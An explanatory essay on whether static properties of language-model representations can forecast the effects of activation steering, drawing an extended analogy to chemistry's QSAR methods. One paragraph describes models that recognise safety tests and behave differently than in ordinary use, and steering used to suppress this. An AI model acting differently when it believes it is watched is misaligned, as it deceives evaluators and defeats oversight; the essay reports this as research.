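# Can Static Properties of Learned Representations Predict the Effects of Steering Them?

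## What is activation steering, and what would it mean to predict it?

Activation steering is a technique for changing what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model runs, the user adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to its internal state. This can make the model write more formally, for example, or refuse fewer requests. The technique works well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others, and people mostly find out which by trying. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers tested whether they could predict the effects of steering from properties of the unsteered model.

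### Layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that turns up in many steering studies, has 26 layers, and each of its vectors holds 2,304 numbers. A layer does not replace the vector that reaches it. It computes something from the vector and adds the result on, which Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes in one line:

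hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + blockₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and carries everything one layer passes to a later one. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

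A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay the same for every text it processes. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, such as those in the residual stream.

Steering takes advantage of the fact that layers communicate by addition. At one chosen layer, the user adds something too:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at that layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The later layers process h′ as they would have processed h.

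### A steering vector from a difference of means

The most common way to compute v is to subtract one average from another. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) named this method contrastive activation addition and used it to steer behaviours including corrigibility, a model's readiness to let people correct or change it.

Their raw material was a set of two-choice questions. One of these tells the model that people would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents; answer A is yes and answer B is no. From each question they made two prompts, identical up to the last letter. One prompt ended with the letter of the corrigible answer and the other with the letter of its opposite. They ran the model on both, recorded the residual stream at one layer at the position of that letter, and subtracted the second recording from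 the first. The topic and wording, which both prompts share, should largely cancel. The average over all the pairs is the steering vector:

v = average of [activation with corrigible answer − activation with opposite answer]

Suppose each activation has three numbers instead of thousands, and the corrigible recordings average (2, 5, 1) while the others average (2, 1, 3). Then v is (0, 4, −2), and adding it at strength 0.5 turns an activation of (1, 1, 1) into (1, 3, 0).

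The letter itself does not cancel, so if A were always the corrigible answer, v would partly be a vector for writing "A". *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) therefore randomised which letter stood for which answer, but its vectors still often worked better when the desired answer had one particular letter.

Whether a steering vector works depends on the behaviour and on what is measured. Panickssery and colleagues tested the corrigibility vector on 50 new questions with Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Without steering, the model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector at strength 1 raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, subtracting the vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding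 it also lowered the score, to 0.60. In free text, however, the smaller 7B model warmly agreed with a user who proposed a diet of desserts when the sycophancy vector was applied at strength 2, and politely warned the user about sugar and fat at strength −2.

### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in the activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the concept is present. The learned weights form a vector of the same length as the activation, so they can also serve as v, but they steer poorly. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma models. On detection, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes scored 0.940 on average and difference-of-means vectors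 scored 0.942. On steering, with a scale from 0 to 2, probes scored 0.098, difference-of-means vectors scored 0.239, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. A direction can therefore separate examples almost perfectly and still be nearly useless for steering, which makes it harder to forecast steering from how clearly a model represents a concept.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply directions without labelled examples. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, often tens of thousands of entries long. Each entry, or feature, has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. The SAE multiplies the encoder direction with the activation, and the feature switches on if the result is high enough. The decoder direction is what the feature then contributes to the rewritten activation, and people steer by adding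 this direction to the residual stream. Users tend to choose a feature by looking at the text that switches it on most strongly, which is evidence about the encoder. Wu and colleagues tested a more careful version of this method, using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

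### History

The idea is older than today's chatbots. In 2013, work on word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, showed that adding and subtracting the vectors could solve some analogies. By 2016, researchers could add a smile to a generated face by moving along a direction inside an image model. For language models, Subramani and colleagues, in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), used gradient descent to search for a separate steering vector for each sentence. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), made a steering vector without a search, by subtracting a model's activations on the word "Hate" from those on "Love". When they added this vector to the model's activations, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Panickssery and colleagues then used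 hundreds of pairs instead of one.

Researchers have since used steering in safety testing, where a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to do this and found that steering could suppress the difference. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, describes how Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along SAE features related to evaluations before its release in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on the effects. An unnoticed side effect of steering could invalidate such a test.

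### What it costs to find out

Making a steering vector takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Finding a layer and strength at which the vector works takes more. They tested every layer of their 7B and 13B models, and the best was layer 13 in the 7B model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

Strength is harder to get right, since too much is as bad as too little. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a theoretical study, proves that as α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and that tokens unrelated to the concept peak first. That leaves a range in which the model favours the concept but its output has not yet collapsed onto a few tokens. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found such a range empirically, using 1.42 million steered answers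 on 150 concepts. Steering below the range left the concept out, steering above it ruined the answer, and the range's position and width varied from concept to concept. Depending on the model and the kind of vector, only 11 to 23 per cent of all the answers succeeded. The right strength also depends on the kind of vector. On two of the three models, probe vectors needed about twenty times the α of difference-of-means vectors.

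A steering vector can also work well on average but fail on individual prompts. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, and on several of them the vector had the opposite of the intended effect for almost half of the inputs.

Testing each candidate setting requires generating full answers to a whole set of prompts and then judging every answer, usually with another language model. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar et al., 2026) tried nine strengths, including zero, on 100 prompts for each SAE feature, or 900 answers per feature. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,384 features would take nearly 15 million answers for one layer of one model. The paper tested between 75 and 300 features in each of its experimental settings. Measuring side effects takes more work, because every answer needs a score for each behaviour that might have changed. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*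 (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) generated about 128,000 answers per model and used a judge model to score each one on 67 behaviours. Its forecasting method, by contrast, learned from roughly 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers.

### Four levels of information

"Predicting steering" can mean quite different things, depending on what the forecaster may look at. It helps to sort the information into four levels.

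The forecasts that need the least input use only weights and don't require running the model. For example, Khan and colleagues measure how crowded a feature's surroundings are. They take the feature's decoder direction from the SAE's weights and compute its cosine similarity to the other decoder directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions).

Other static properties are measured from activations on ordinary text, meaning any text that the model processes without steering. Billa applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers and counts how often the correct next token ranks first. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses the contrast pairs from which the steering vector is computed. Braun measures how closely the activation differences within each pair agree in direction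 across pairs, and how cleanly the positive and negative examples separate.

A forecaster may also look at a few tokens of the steered run. Fan and colleagues steer the model while it generates up to six tokens, then compare its activations with those of the unsteered model on the same tokens. A classifier uses this comparison to predict whether the full answer will succeed. This avoids generating most of the answer and judging the result, but it still requires steering the model first.

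Finally, a forecaster can use the measured effects of other steering vectors. If earlier experiments have shown what fifty vectors do, the forecaster can guess that a new one will act like the most similar of the fifty. Ong and colleagues include this method in their comparison only as a reference, because it requires the experiments that a forecast is meant to avoid.

Descriptors are static only if they can be computed from the model's weights and ordinary text, without steering the model. A prediction based on static descriptors can still depend on steering experiments. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) computes only static descriptors for each SAE feature, some from the decoder directions and some from the feature's activity on 2,048 short Wikipedia passages. Duan then fits a regression on features whose steering effects are already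 known and applies it to features left out of the fit. Chemists do the same with quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSAR), statistical models that predict what a molecule does from its structure. They fit a model to tested molecules and use it to rank untested ones. In both fields, this method saves experiments only on new cases, and only as long as the fitted model holds for them.

### How to read a rank correlation

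Most of the results are Spearman rank correlations, written ρ (rho), which compare two orderings and ignore the sizes of the underlying values. Here are five concepts with invented values for a static descriptor and for the change in behaviour, in percentage points, that steering caused.

| Concept | Descriptor | Rank | Measured change | Rank | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
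| Formality | 0.90 | 1 | 31 | 2 | 1 |
| Sycophancy | 0.70 | 2 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0.50 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Humour | 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Emoji use | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. For n items without ties, ρ is 1 − 6 × (that sum) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orderings give +1, reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated orderings give values near 0. If steering had moved sycophancy by 90 points instead of 44, ρ would still be 0.8. Five items are also very few. Eight of the 120 possible orderings score 0.8 or better, so a random ordering would score that high one time in fifteen.

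Ong and colleagues give two reasons for using ranks. First, a judge's scores indicate which answer has more of a quality, but the steps between scores may not be equal. Second, when the researchers repeated their measurements, the order of the effects was much more consistent than their sizes.

A descriptor with a good ρ may still fail to predict amounts. Khan and colleagues got their best result on 73 features of Gemma-2-9B, where they found a ρ of −0.546 between the crowding of a feature's surroundings and the strength it needed, meaning that crowded features tended to need less. But when they tried to predict the required strength itself, their regression explained almost none of the variation, which they attributed to the coarse grid of strengths they had tested. Someone using that descriptor would know which features to try first but would still have to search for the strength.

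## What is QSAR, and how well does the comparison fit?

A QSAR is an equation that estimates how strongly a molecule acts on an enzyme, a cell or an animal from the molecule's properties. Chemists want these equations because testing is expensive. *Developments in Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships (QSAR)* (Holmes, 1976) cites an estimate that random synthesis and testing yield one new drug for every 200,000 compounds.

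The idea behind QSAR goes back to 1868, when Crum-Brown and Fraser wrote that a compound's physiological activity is a function of its chemical structure, but they had no way to express structure in numbers. Around 1900, Meyer and Overton found that narcotics act at lower concentrations when they dissolve more readily in oil than in water. Researchers first combined this property with others in a single equation about sixty years later.

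### The Hansch equation

Corwin Hansch, a chemist at Pomona College in California, began in 1946 by studying synthetic plant hormones with a botanist, Robert Muir. Hansch (1969), in *A Quantitative Approach to Biochemical Structure-Activity Relationships*, recalls that they tried to explain the hormones' activity by electronic effects and ignored a colleague's arguments about oil and water. Hansch came round to those arguments during a sabbatical in 1960. Toshio Fujita then suggested adding the two effects together. Kubinyi (1993), in *QSAR*, a textbook, dates the modern field to 1964, when Hansch and Fujita published their method. The general equation is:

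log(1/C) = −k₁(log P)² + k₂ log P + k₃σ + k₄

C is the concentration that produces a standard response, such as narcosis in tadpoles. Potent compounds work at low concentrations, so they have a high log(1/C). Each one-unit increase means that a tenth of the concentration produces the same response.

P measures a compound's hydrophobicity, its preference for oil over water. Chemists let the compound spread between water and octanol, an oily alcohol, and divide its concentration in the octanol by its concentration in the water. A log P of 2 means the concentration in the octanol is a hundred times as high.

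The electronic effect is σ, a constant Louis Hammett introduced in the 1930s. It describes how strongly an attached group of atoms pulls electrons from the rest of the molecule, and Hammett derived it from how much the group strengthens benzoic acid. The constants k₁ to k₄ come from fitting the equation to compounds already tested.

The squared term gives log P an optimum. Hansch reasoned that very water-soluble molecules cannot cross fatty membranes, and that very fat-soluble ones stick in the first membrane they reach. For barbiturates that put mice to sleep, the fitted equation was log(1/C) = −0.44(log P)² + 1.58 log P + 1.93, which peaks at a log P of 1.8. The predicted log(1/C) is about 3.3 at the peak and about 2.9 at a log P of either 0.8 or 2.8.

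A rank correlation (ρ) would miss such a relationship. Among barbiturates spread evenly around the peak, ρ between log P and potency would be close to 0, even though log P largely determines potency. Many steering results are rank correlations, so a weak ρ doesn't rule out a useful descriptor whose best value lies in the middle of its range.

### A worked example

Kubinyi's lecture slides, *QSAR*, contain measurements on 22 compounds that counteract adrenaline. All of them share the same core, a ring with two positions (meta and para) at which chemists attached hydrogen, fluorine, chlorine, bromine, iodine or a methyl group. For a series like this, one can replace log P with π, the change in log P that an attached group causes compared with hydrogen. The fitted equation has no squared term, and it uses σ⁺, a variant of σ:

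log(1/C) = 1.151π − 1.464σ⁺ + 7.817

Bromine in the para position has a π of 1.02 and a σ⁺ of 0.15, so the estimate is 1.174 − 0.220 + 7.817, or 8.77. The measured value was 8.89, so the equation overestimates the required concentration by a factor of 1.3. Its largest error is a factor of 2.7, for the compound with a para methyl group, which has an estimated value of 8.87 and a measured value of 9.30. The most potent compound is over a hundred times as potent as the least, so the equation still ranks the compounds usefully despite errors of this size.

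The signs also tell a chemist something. Oil-loving groups raise the potency, and groups that pull electrons away lower it.

The correlation between fitted and measured values is 0.945, so the equation accounts for 89 per cent of the variance. In cross-validation, where each compound's value is estimated from an equation fitted without that compound, the figure is 84 per cent.

### Free-Wilson analysis

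Free and Wilson published a different method in the same year, 1964, using ten antibiotics of the tetracycline family. They measured no properties at all. Their method gives each group in each position its own constant, and the estimate is the sum of these constants and a baseline:

log(1/C) = μ + Σaᵢⱼ

Here μ is the activity of a reference compound, usually the one with only hydrogens, and aᵢⱼ is the contribution of group i in position j. In Kubinyi's series, μ is 7.82 and para bromine contributes 1.02, which gives a predicted activity of 8.84. Across all 22 compounds, the typical error is almost the same as with the Hansch equation (0.194 against 0.196), but Free-Wilson analysis has to fit ten contributions instead of two coefficients.

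The difference matters more for new compounds. None of the 22 has a cyano group, so Free-Wilson analysis has no constant for one. With the Hansch equation, a chemist can look up π and σ⁺ for a cyano group and calculate the new compound's activity. Holmes similarly notes that Free-Wilson constants from one family of drugs are no use for a different family with a different effect, whereas Hansch's group had applied the same published constants in more than 2,000 equations.

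Both methods assume that contributions add up, but often they don't. *Assessment of additive/nonadditive effects in structure−activity relationships* (Patel, Gillet and Howe, 2008) examined eight nearly complete sets of combinations and found clearly additive behaviour in only half of them.

### Descriptors and how chemists choose them

Log P, π, σ and molar refractivity (which mostly reflects a group's bulk) are physicochemical descriptors. Each is a single number with a physical meaning.

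A fingerprint is a long list of numbers that records which small fragments a molecule contains. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (Guo and Ding, 2026) uses one common type, the extended-connectivity fingerprint, which encodes the neighbourhood of each atom. Fingerprints require no theory about which property matters, but a single entry may be hard to interpret.

Three-dimensional descriptors account for the molecule's shape. In comparative molecular field analysis, which dates from 1988, chemists superimpose the molecules of a series inside a grid and calculate the steric and electrostatic forces at every grid point. This gives thousands of values per molecule. Ordinary regression does not work with more variables than molecules, so the method uses partial least squares, which condenses the values into a few combinations before fitting the model.

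Choosing descriptors is a large part of the work because there are so many. *QSAR*, a 2008 teaching text by Senderowitz, Cohen and Cohen, mentions a program that calculates 1,612. A chemist who knows the series can choose by hand, for instance including molar refractivity if bulky groups seem to help. Otherwise, a program can start with the descriptor that correlates best with activity and keep adding the next most useful one, or start with all of them and remove those that contribute nothing. Even ten descriptors allow 1,023 combinations, and some will fit the data by chance. Kubinyi complained in 1993 that some published equations reflected little more than their authors' patience in trying variables.

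Most static descriptors in steering research are of the physicochemical type. For example, the crowding around an SAE feature is a single number whose meaning a researcher can explain.

### The OECD principles

QSAR predictions can play a part in decisions about whether a chemical is safe, so regulators need a way to judge them. In 2004, the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of industrialised countries, agreed on five principles. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) explains how to check them:

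1. A defined endpoint. The developer states exactly what the model predicts, including the unit, the timescale and the type of test, because different tests of the same property can disagree.
2. An unambiguous algorithm. The description of the equation, descriptors and software must be good enough for someone else to reproduce a prediction.
3. A defined domain of applicability. The developer specifies the kinds of molecule for which the predictions are reliable.
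4. Appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity. Developers can assess fit and robustness with the data they used to build the model. For predictivity they need compounds that had no part in building it.
5. A mechanistic interpretation, if possible. The developer explains why these descriptors should affect this endpoint, and whether the explanation came before or after the fit.

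A good fit alone can be meaningless. Kubinyi's slides reproduce several toxicity equations, each based on two compounds, from a US Environmental Protection Agency website. The equations fit perfectly because a straight line can always pass through two points.

The 2023 framework adds principles for individual predictions, because a valid model can still make a bad prediction. The input must be correct, the substance must lie within the domain of applicability, the prediction must be reliable, and the outcome must suit the regulator's purpose. Some of the experts who drafted the framework also wanted guidance on measuring predictivity for new compounds, but the framework omits it on the grounds that scientists have not agreed on a method. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024) adds a standard form for reporting results that combine several predictions.

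The distinction between a model and a single prediction also applies to steering. A user can't infer from a good average correlation over 73 SAE features whether the forecast for the next feature is reliable.

### QSAR in 2026

Small models are still competitive. Guo and Ding compared four families of methods on 26 endpoints, such as solubility, toxicity and activity against tuberculosis. The smallest were classical models, mostly collections of decision trees that use fingerprints or other descriptors. The others were neural networks that process the molecule as a graph, language models pretrained on molecules written as text, and rules written by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Classical models came first in 47.4 per cent of 156 comparisons, pretrained models in 28.8 per cent, graph networks in 21.8 per cent and the rules in 1.9 per cent. The two chatbots wrote their rules in advance, so the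 last figure is weak evidence of how well they could do if asked about each test molecule directly.

The ranking depended heavily on how Guo and Ding split the molecules into training and test sets. With a random split, classical models won 73.1 per cent of the comparisons. When whole clusters of similar molecules went into the test set together, their share fell to 21.2 per cent. That comparison somewhat favours the neural networks, because it scored them at the point in training where they did best on the test molecules. The networks won less often when Guo and Ding instead averaged the last three rounds of training.

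The split also mattered far more than the choice of method. On the toxicity endpoints, the classical models' score dropped from 0.635 on the random split to 0.442 on the clustered one (a perfect score is 1). The average gap between the classical models and either kind of neural network was at most 0.041. A regression on a few descriptors, like the one Duan uses for SAE features, is therefore still a reasonable choice, but its score on a random split may be a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar features.

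Regulators usually weigh QSAR predictions together with experimental data, according to COM, the committee that advises the UK government on chemicals that damage genes.

### Mapping QSAR onto steering

No published study appears to apply QSAR to activation steering by name. The comparison is an analogy, and the researchers who tried to predict the effects of steering did not design their studies as QSAR. The closest connection between the fields is work that applies steering to chemistry. *Steering Vector Fields for Property-Controlled Molecular Generation with Chemical Language Models* uses activation steering on models that generate molecules, to change molecular properties such as log P.

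The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| QSAR | Activation steering |
|---|---|
| Molecule | Steering vector, or an SAE feature that supplies one |
| Enzyme, cell or animal | Language model processing a prompt |
| Assay | Steering run: generate answers and score them |
| Dose | Steering strength |
| Activity | Steerability |
| Toxicity | Side effects |
| Molecular descriptor | Static descriptor |
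| Series of related molecules | Vectors made by the same method at the same layer |

Steering strength is similar enough to drug dose that steering researchers have borrowed pharmacology's vocabulary. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), a study of models with weights stored at reduced precision, has "Dose-Response" in its subtitle. It measures how much capability models lose when steered, mainly on maths problems, and compares the losses at strengths that produce the same behavioural effect. Pharmacologists likewise compare the toxicity of two drugs at doses that work equally well.

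Hansch's endpoint, however, is the dose, C, needed for a fixed response. Steering researchers often measure the response to a fixed dose instead, as Panickssery and colleagues did when they added each vector at strength 1. The closest steering equivalent to C is the strength that an SAE feature requires, which Khan and colleagues tried to predict.

What counts as a series is also less clear in steering. Kubinyi's slides illustrate the problem with 20 compounds from two chemical classes that bind to the enzyme papain. Binding correlates with the bulk of the attached group at 0.71 in one class and 0.81 in the other, but at only 0.15 over all 20 compounds, because one class binds much more weakly. Adding a variable for the class raises the overall correlation to 0.97. Steering vectors can differ as much as these classes do, since probe vectors can need a far higher strength than difference-of-means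 vectors. Pooling the two kinds could hide a real relationship or create a false one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Chemists have no equations that fully describe a mouse, so they have to fit a model or run a test to find out how a molecule affects one. A language model's equations are known, so anyone with the weights can compute the exact effect of a steering vector on the next-token probabilities, although judging the finished text still involves some noise.

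A model's derivatives can also be computed. *Power Steering*, a post on the Alignment Forum, finds steering vectors from the Jacobian between two layers, a matrix that describes how small changes at the earlier layer affect the later one. Computing a derivative at steering strength zero requires only the unsteered model, so the derivative is a static descriptor, though it has no counterpart in chemistry. It describes only the effects of small changes, so it doesn't give the strength at which a token's probability peaks.

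Measuring a steering effect also takes little work compared with synthesising a compound and testing it on animals, so a predictor of steering is useful only if it takes less work than running the intervention. Whether it does depends on the number of candidates. Suppose a researcher tests 200 SAE features at 900 answers each, the rate in Khan and colleagues' study, and fits a regression to the results. That takes 180,000 answers, which is worthwhile for someone who would otherwise need nearly 15 million to rank a whole dictionary. Someone with ten candidates could test them all with 9,000 answers and would not need the regression. Predicting side effects is easier to justify because they take more work to measure.

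A steering vector is specific to the model it came from, and its numbers have no meaning in another model, even one with activations of the same length. Chemists can test the same molecule in different organisms, though its effect may not carry over. Kubinyi describes an early success with antihistamines, where the fitted relationship for a series of compounds was "beautiful". One compound from the series reached clinical development but had almost no effect in humans. It was, he writes, "only a drug for guinea pigs". Steering researchers have to make a new vector for each model and recompute its descriptors, so they lack Hansch's advantage of published constants that work everywhere.

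The most serious difference from QSAR is that in steering, the system changes with every prompt. Kubinyi notes that differences between two drugs depend only on their structures as long as the biological system stays constant. In steering, the user adds the same vector v to an activation h that differs for every prompt and token. Braun found that the size of the effect varies from sample to sample.

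*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests a reason. The study steered between languages using difference-of-means vectors computed from Wikipedia articles. Activations from different languages lay in separate regions, or basins, so the study's method chooses a steering strength for each input that puts the steered activation inside a basin. If the right strength depends on where the activation starts, it can't be computed from v alone.

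*Steering Vector Fields for Property-Controlled Molecular Generation with Chemical Language Models* provides similar evidence from models that write molecules. A single fixed vector had the desired effect in just over half of the experiments. Vectors recomputed from the model's current internal state produced larger shifts, but the model then wrote fewer valid molecules. A descriptor of the vector alone can at best predict its average effect across prompts. Predicting the effect on a particular prompt would also require descriptors of the prompt.

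## What exactly is being predicted?

The first OECD principle is to have a defined endpoint, but steering researchers have not agreed on one. They have measured success in at least five ways, and a vector can do well on one measure and badly on another. A correlation with "steerability" therefore means little unless the reader knows how steerability was measured.

### Scores based on answer probabilities

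Tan and colleagues define steerability using two-choice questions like those of Panickssery and colleagues. They start from logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. For each question, they calculate

m = logit(desired answer) − logit(other answer)

They average m over the test questions at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, then fit a straight line to the seven averages. The slope of that line is the steerability. For example, if the average m rises by 2 for each unit of α, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means the vector tends to push the model the wrong way. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), for example, still uses this measure.

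Tan and colleagues expected logits to respond more linearly to changes in the activations than probabilities do. But a high slope doesn't guarantee that steering will change the model's answer. When m rises from −6 to −3, the desired answer's share of the probability goes from 0.2 to 4.7 per cent, so the model still gives the other answer. An equal rise, from −1.5 to 1.5, takes the share from 18 to 82 per cent.

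A shift in m also doesn't show that the model can still write coherent, relevant text. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of the prompts. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logit difference, but the resulting text was often incoherent or off-topic.

Braun also reports the share of anti-steerable examples, meaning those that the vector pushes the wrong way:

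anti-steerable share = (examples with a lower m when steered) / (all examples)

A low share means the vector works consistently, but the effect may still be tiny, because a rise of 0.01 counts as much as a rise of 5.

Billa measures probability directly, on prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," followed by "Thursday". The steering vector pushes the model towards one target answer, and Billa adds it on prompts where a different answer is correct:

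ΔP = average of [P(target) with steering − P(target) without steering]

This is easy to interpret, but steering succeeds here when it makes the model wrong, as when Billa steers prompts about London towards "Paris". ΔP also doesn't measure effects on the text after the first token. To account for damage elsewhere, Billa also calculates an efficiency score, dividing ΔP by how much the vector changes the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts.

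### The strength a vector needs

Khan and colleagues fix the effect and look for the strength that produces it:

α* = the smallest α for which B(α) − B(0) ≥ 0.10

B(α) is the share of 100 prompts that the model refuses at strength α, so α* is the strength that adds ten percentage points of refusals. The eight positive strengths tested were between 0.25 and 20. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with the smaller of two SAEs, 88 of 100 features reached the threshold, 87 of them at a strength of 2, 3 or 5. The other 12 were censored, meaning we know only that their α* is above 20. At layer 36 of the larger Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 features were censored.

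A low α* doesn't imply a large maximum effect. Suppose vector A raises the refusal rate by 10 points at strength 1 but never by more than 15, while vector B needs strength 3 to raise it by 10 points but can raise it by 60. A has the lower α*, but B is better for anyone who needs a large effect. Pharmacologists distinguish potency, which is how small a dose produces a given effect, from efficacy, which is the maximum effect.

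Measuring at one strength mixes the two up. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps with tools. Pinto fitted a curve of effect against strength in each setting and located its midpoint. Llama-3.1-8B reached its midpoint at a strength of 5.9 as an agent and 4.8 in chat, while Qwen2.5-7B reached its midpoint at 20.6 as an agent and 33.0 in chat. Yet at one of the tested strengths for each model, the effect in the agent was about the same size as in chat (1.00 and 1.04 times), so measuring only at that strength would suggest no difference between the settings. In all five cases that Pinto could score this way, steering looked stronger in the agent at some strengths and weaker at others.

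### Do multiple-choice results carry over to free text?

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) objects that multiple-choice tests don't represent real use. Tan and colleagues accept that open-ended text is what ultimately matters, but they used multiple choice because it can be scored objectively and because earlier work found that results from the two formats generally agree.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found that this depends on the behaviour. For each behaviour in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Raj chose the steering strength with the largest multiple-choice effect among those that lowered scores by no more than three percentage points on each of three knowledge and reasoning tests. The models then answered 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 4.

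Steering changed sycophancy as intended, from an average of 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with the vector subtracted and 2.77 with it added. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered refusal from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered refusal slightly, to 2.51. Both adding and subtracting the hallucination vector raised hallucination from 1.86 to about 2.08. Raj also had to drop 12 of 288 sets of answers because Llama 3.1 did not stop generating text. Accuracy on school maths problems, which were not used to choose the steering strengths, fell by 10 points on average, but the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 conditions.

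*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives more support for using multiple choice. In its tests, difference-of-means vectors beat the alternatives on most datasets in both formats. But this result compares methods, while most forecasts rank behaviours or features. Raj's results cast doubt on using multiple choice to rank behaviours.

### ASTEER: a verdict on the whole answer

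Fan and colleagues avoid the problem by judging finished answers. Their dataset, ASTEER, covers 150 concepts and 50 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They made a difference-of-means vector and a probe vector for each concept, using 50 examples with the concept and 50 without it. They tested the difference-of-means vectors at 45 strengths and the probe vectors at 18, on three small models. That gives 150 × 50 × (45 + 18) × 3, or about 1.42 million steered answers.

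GPT-5-nano gave each answer one of three verdicts. "Too little" means the answer makes sense but lacks the concept. "Success" means it has the concept and still responds coherently to the prompt. "Too much" means it no longer responds coherently to the prompt. Three people checked 600 answers. Their agreement with GPT-5-nano, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.83. Agreement between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was 0.74.

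The table gives the percentage of successful answers. Fan and colleagues left out concept-prompt pairs where the unsteered answer already succeeded.

| Model | Vector | All concepts | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 18.7 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 10.7 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 22.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
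| Gemma-2-2B | Probe | 23.2 | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | 16.1 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe | 18.4 | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

These rates are low partly because they average over every strength tested, including many that were far too weak or too strong. A different set of strengths would give different rates, so the rates don't show how many concepts one can steer at the right strength. For the same reason, the table can't show whether probe vectors are better than difference-of-means vectors.

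Low-level concepts concern the form of the text, such as emojis or capital letters. Mid-level concepts concern its manner, such as a formal tone or an explicit warning, and high-level concepts concern a persona, a topic or the overall framing. Low-level concepts did worst in all six rows. Fan and colleagues suggest that steering vectors capture surface features of text less well than more abstract ones. Another possible reason is that the low-level list contains stricter requirements, such as "exactly 3 bullet points", which is harder to satisfy than "mentions music".

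For every model and kind of vector, success rose with strength and then fell. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* explains this mathematically for a simplified model. The probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, rising with the steering strength α and then levelling off. The model's error in predicting ordinary text also rises, growing with α² near α = 0 in whichever direction one steers. In real transformers, the output at very high strengths depends only on the steering vector, not the prompt. In experiments on eleven models, the error rose on both sides of zero every time, and the S-shaped curve appeared in most cases.

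The judge is instructed to check whether an answer is coherent and relevant, but not whether it is true, so a fluent falsehood can count as a success. The verdicts also don't work as a numerical scale. Fan and colleagues code them as 0, 1 and 2, with 1 meaning success, so a vector that did too little half the time and too much the other half would average 1, the same as a vector that always succeeded. SteerBoost, the predictor they trained on ASTEER, therefore treats the verdicts as three separate classes.

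### What an average over prompts hides

Two concepts can both have a steerability of 1 even if one has a slope of 1 on every prompt and the other has a slope of 3 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest. A forecast of 1 is right for both, but steering with the second concept's vector would have the opposite of the intended effect on half of the prompts.

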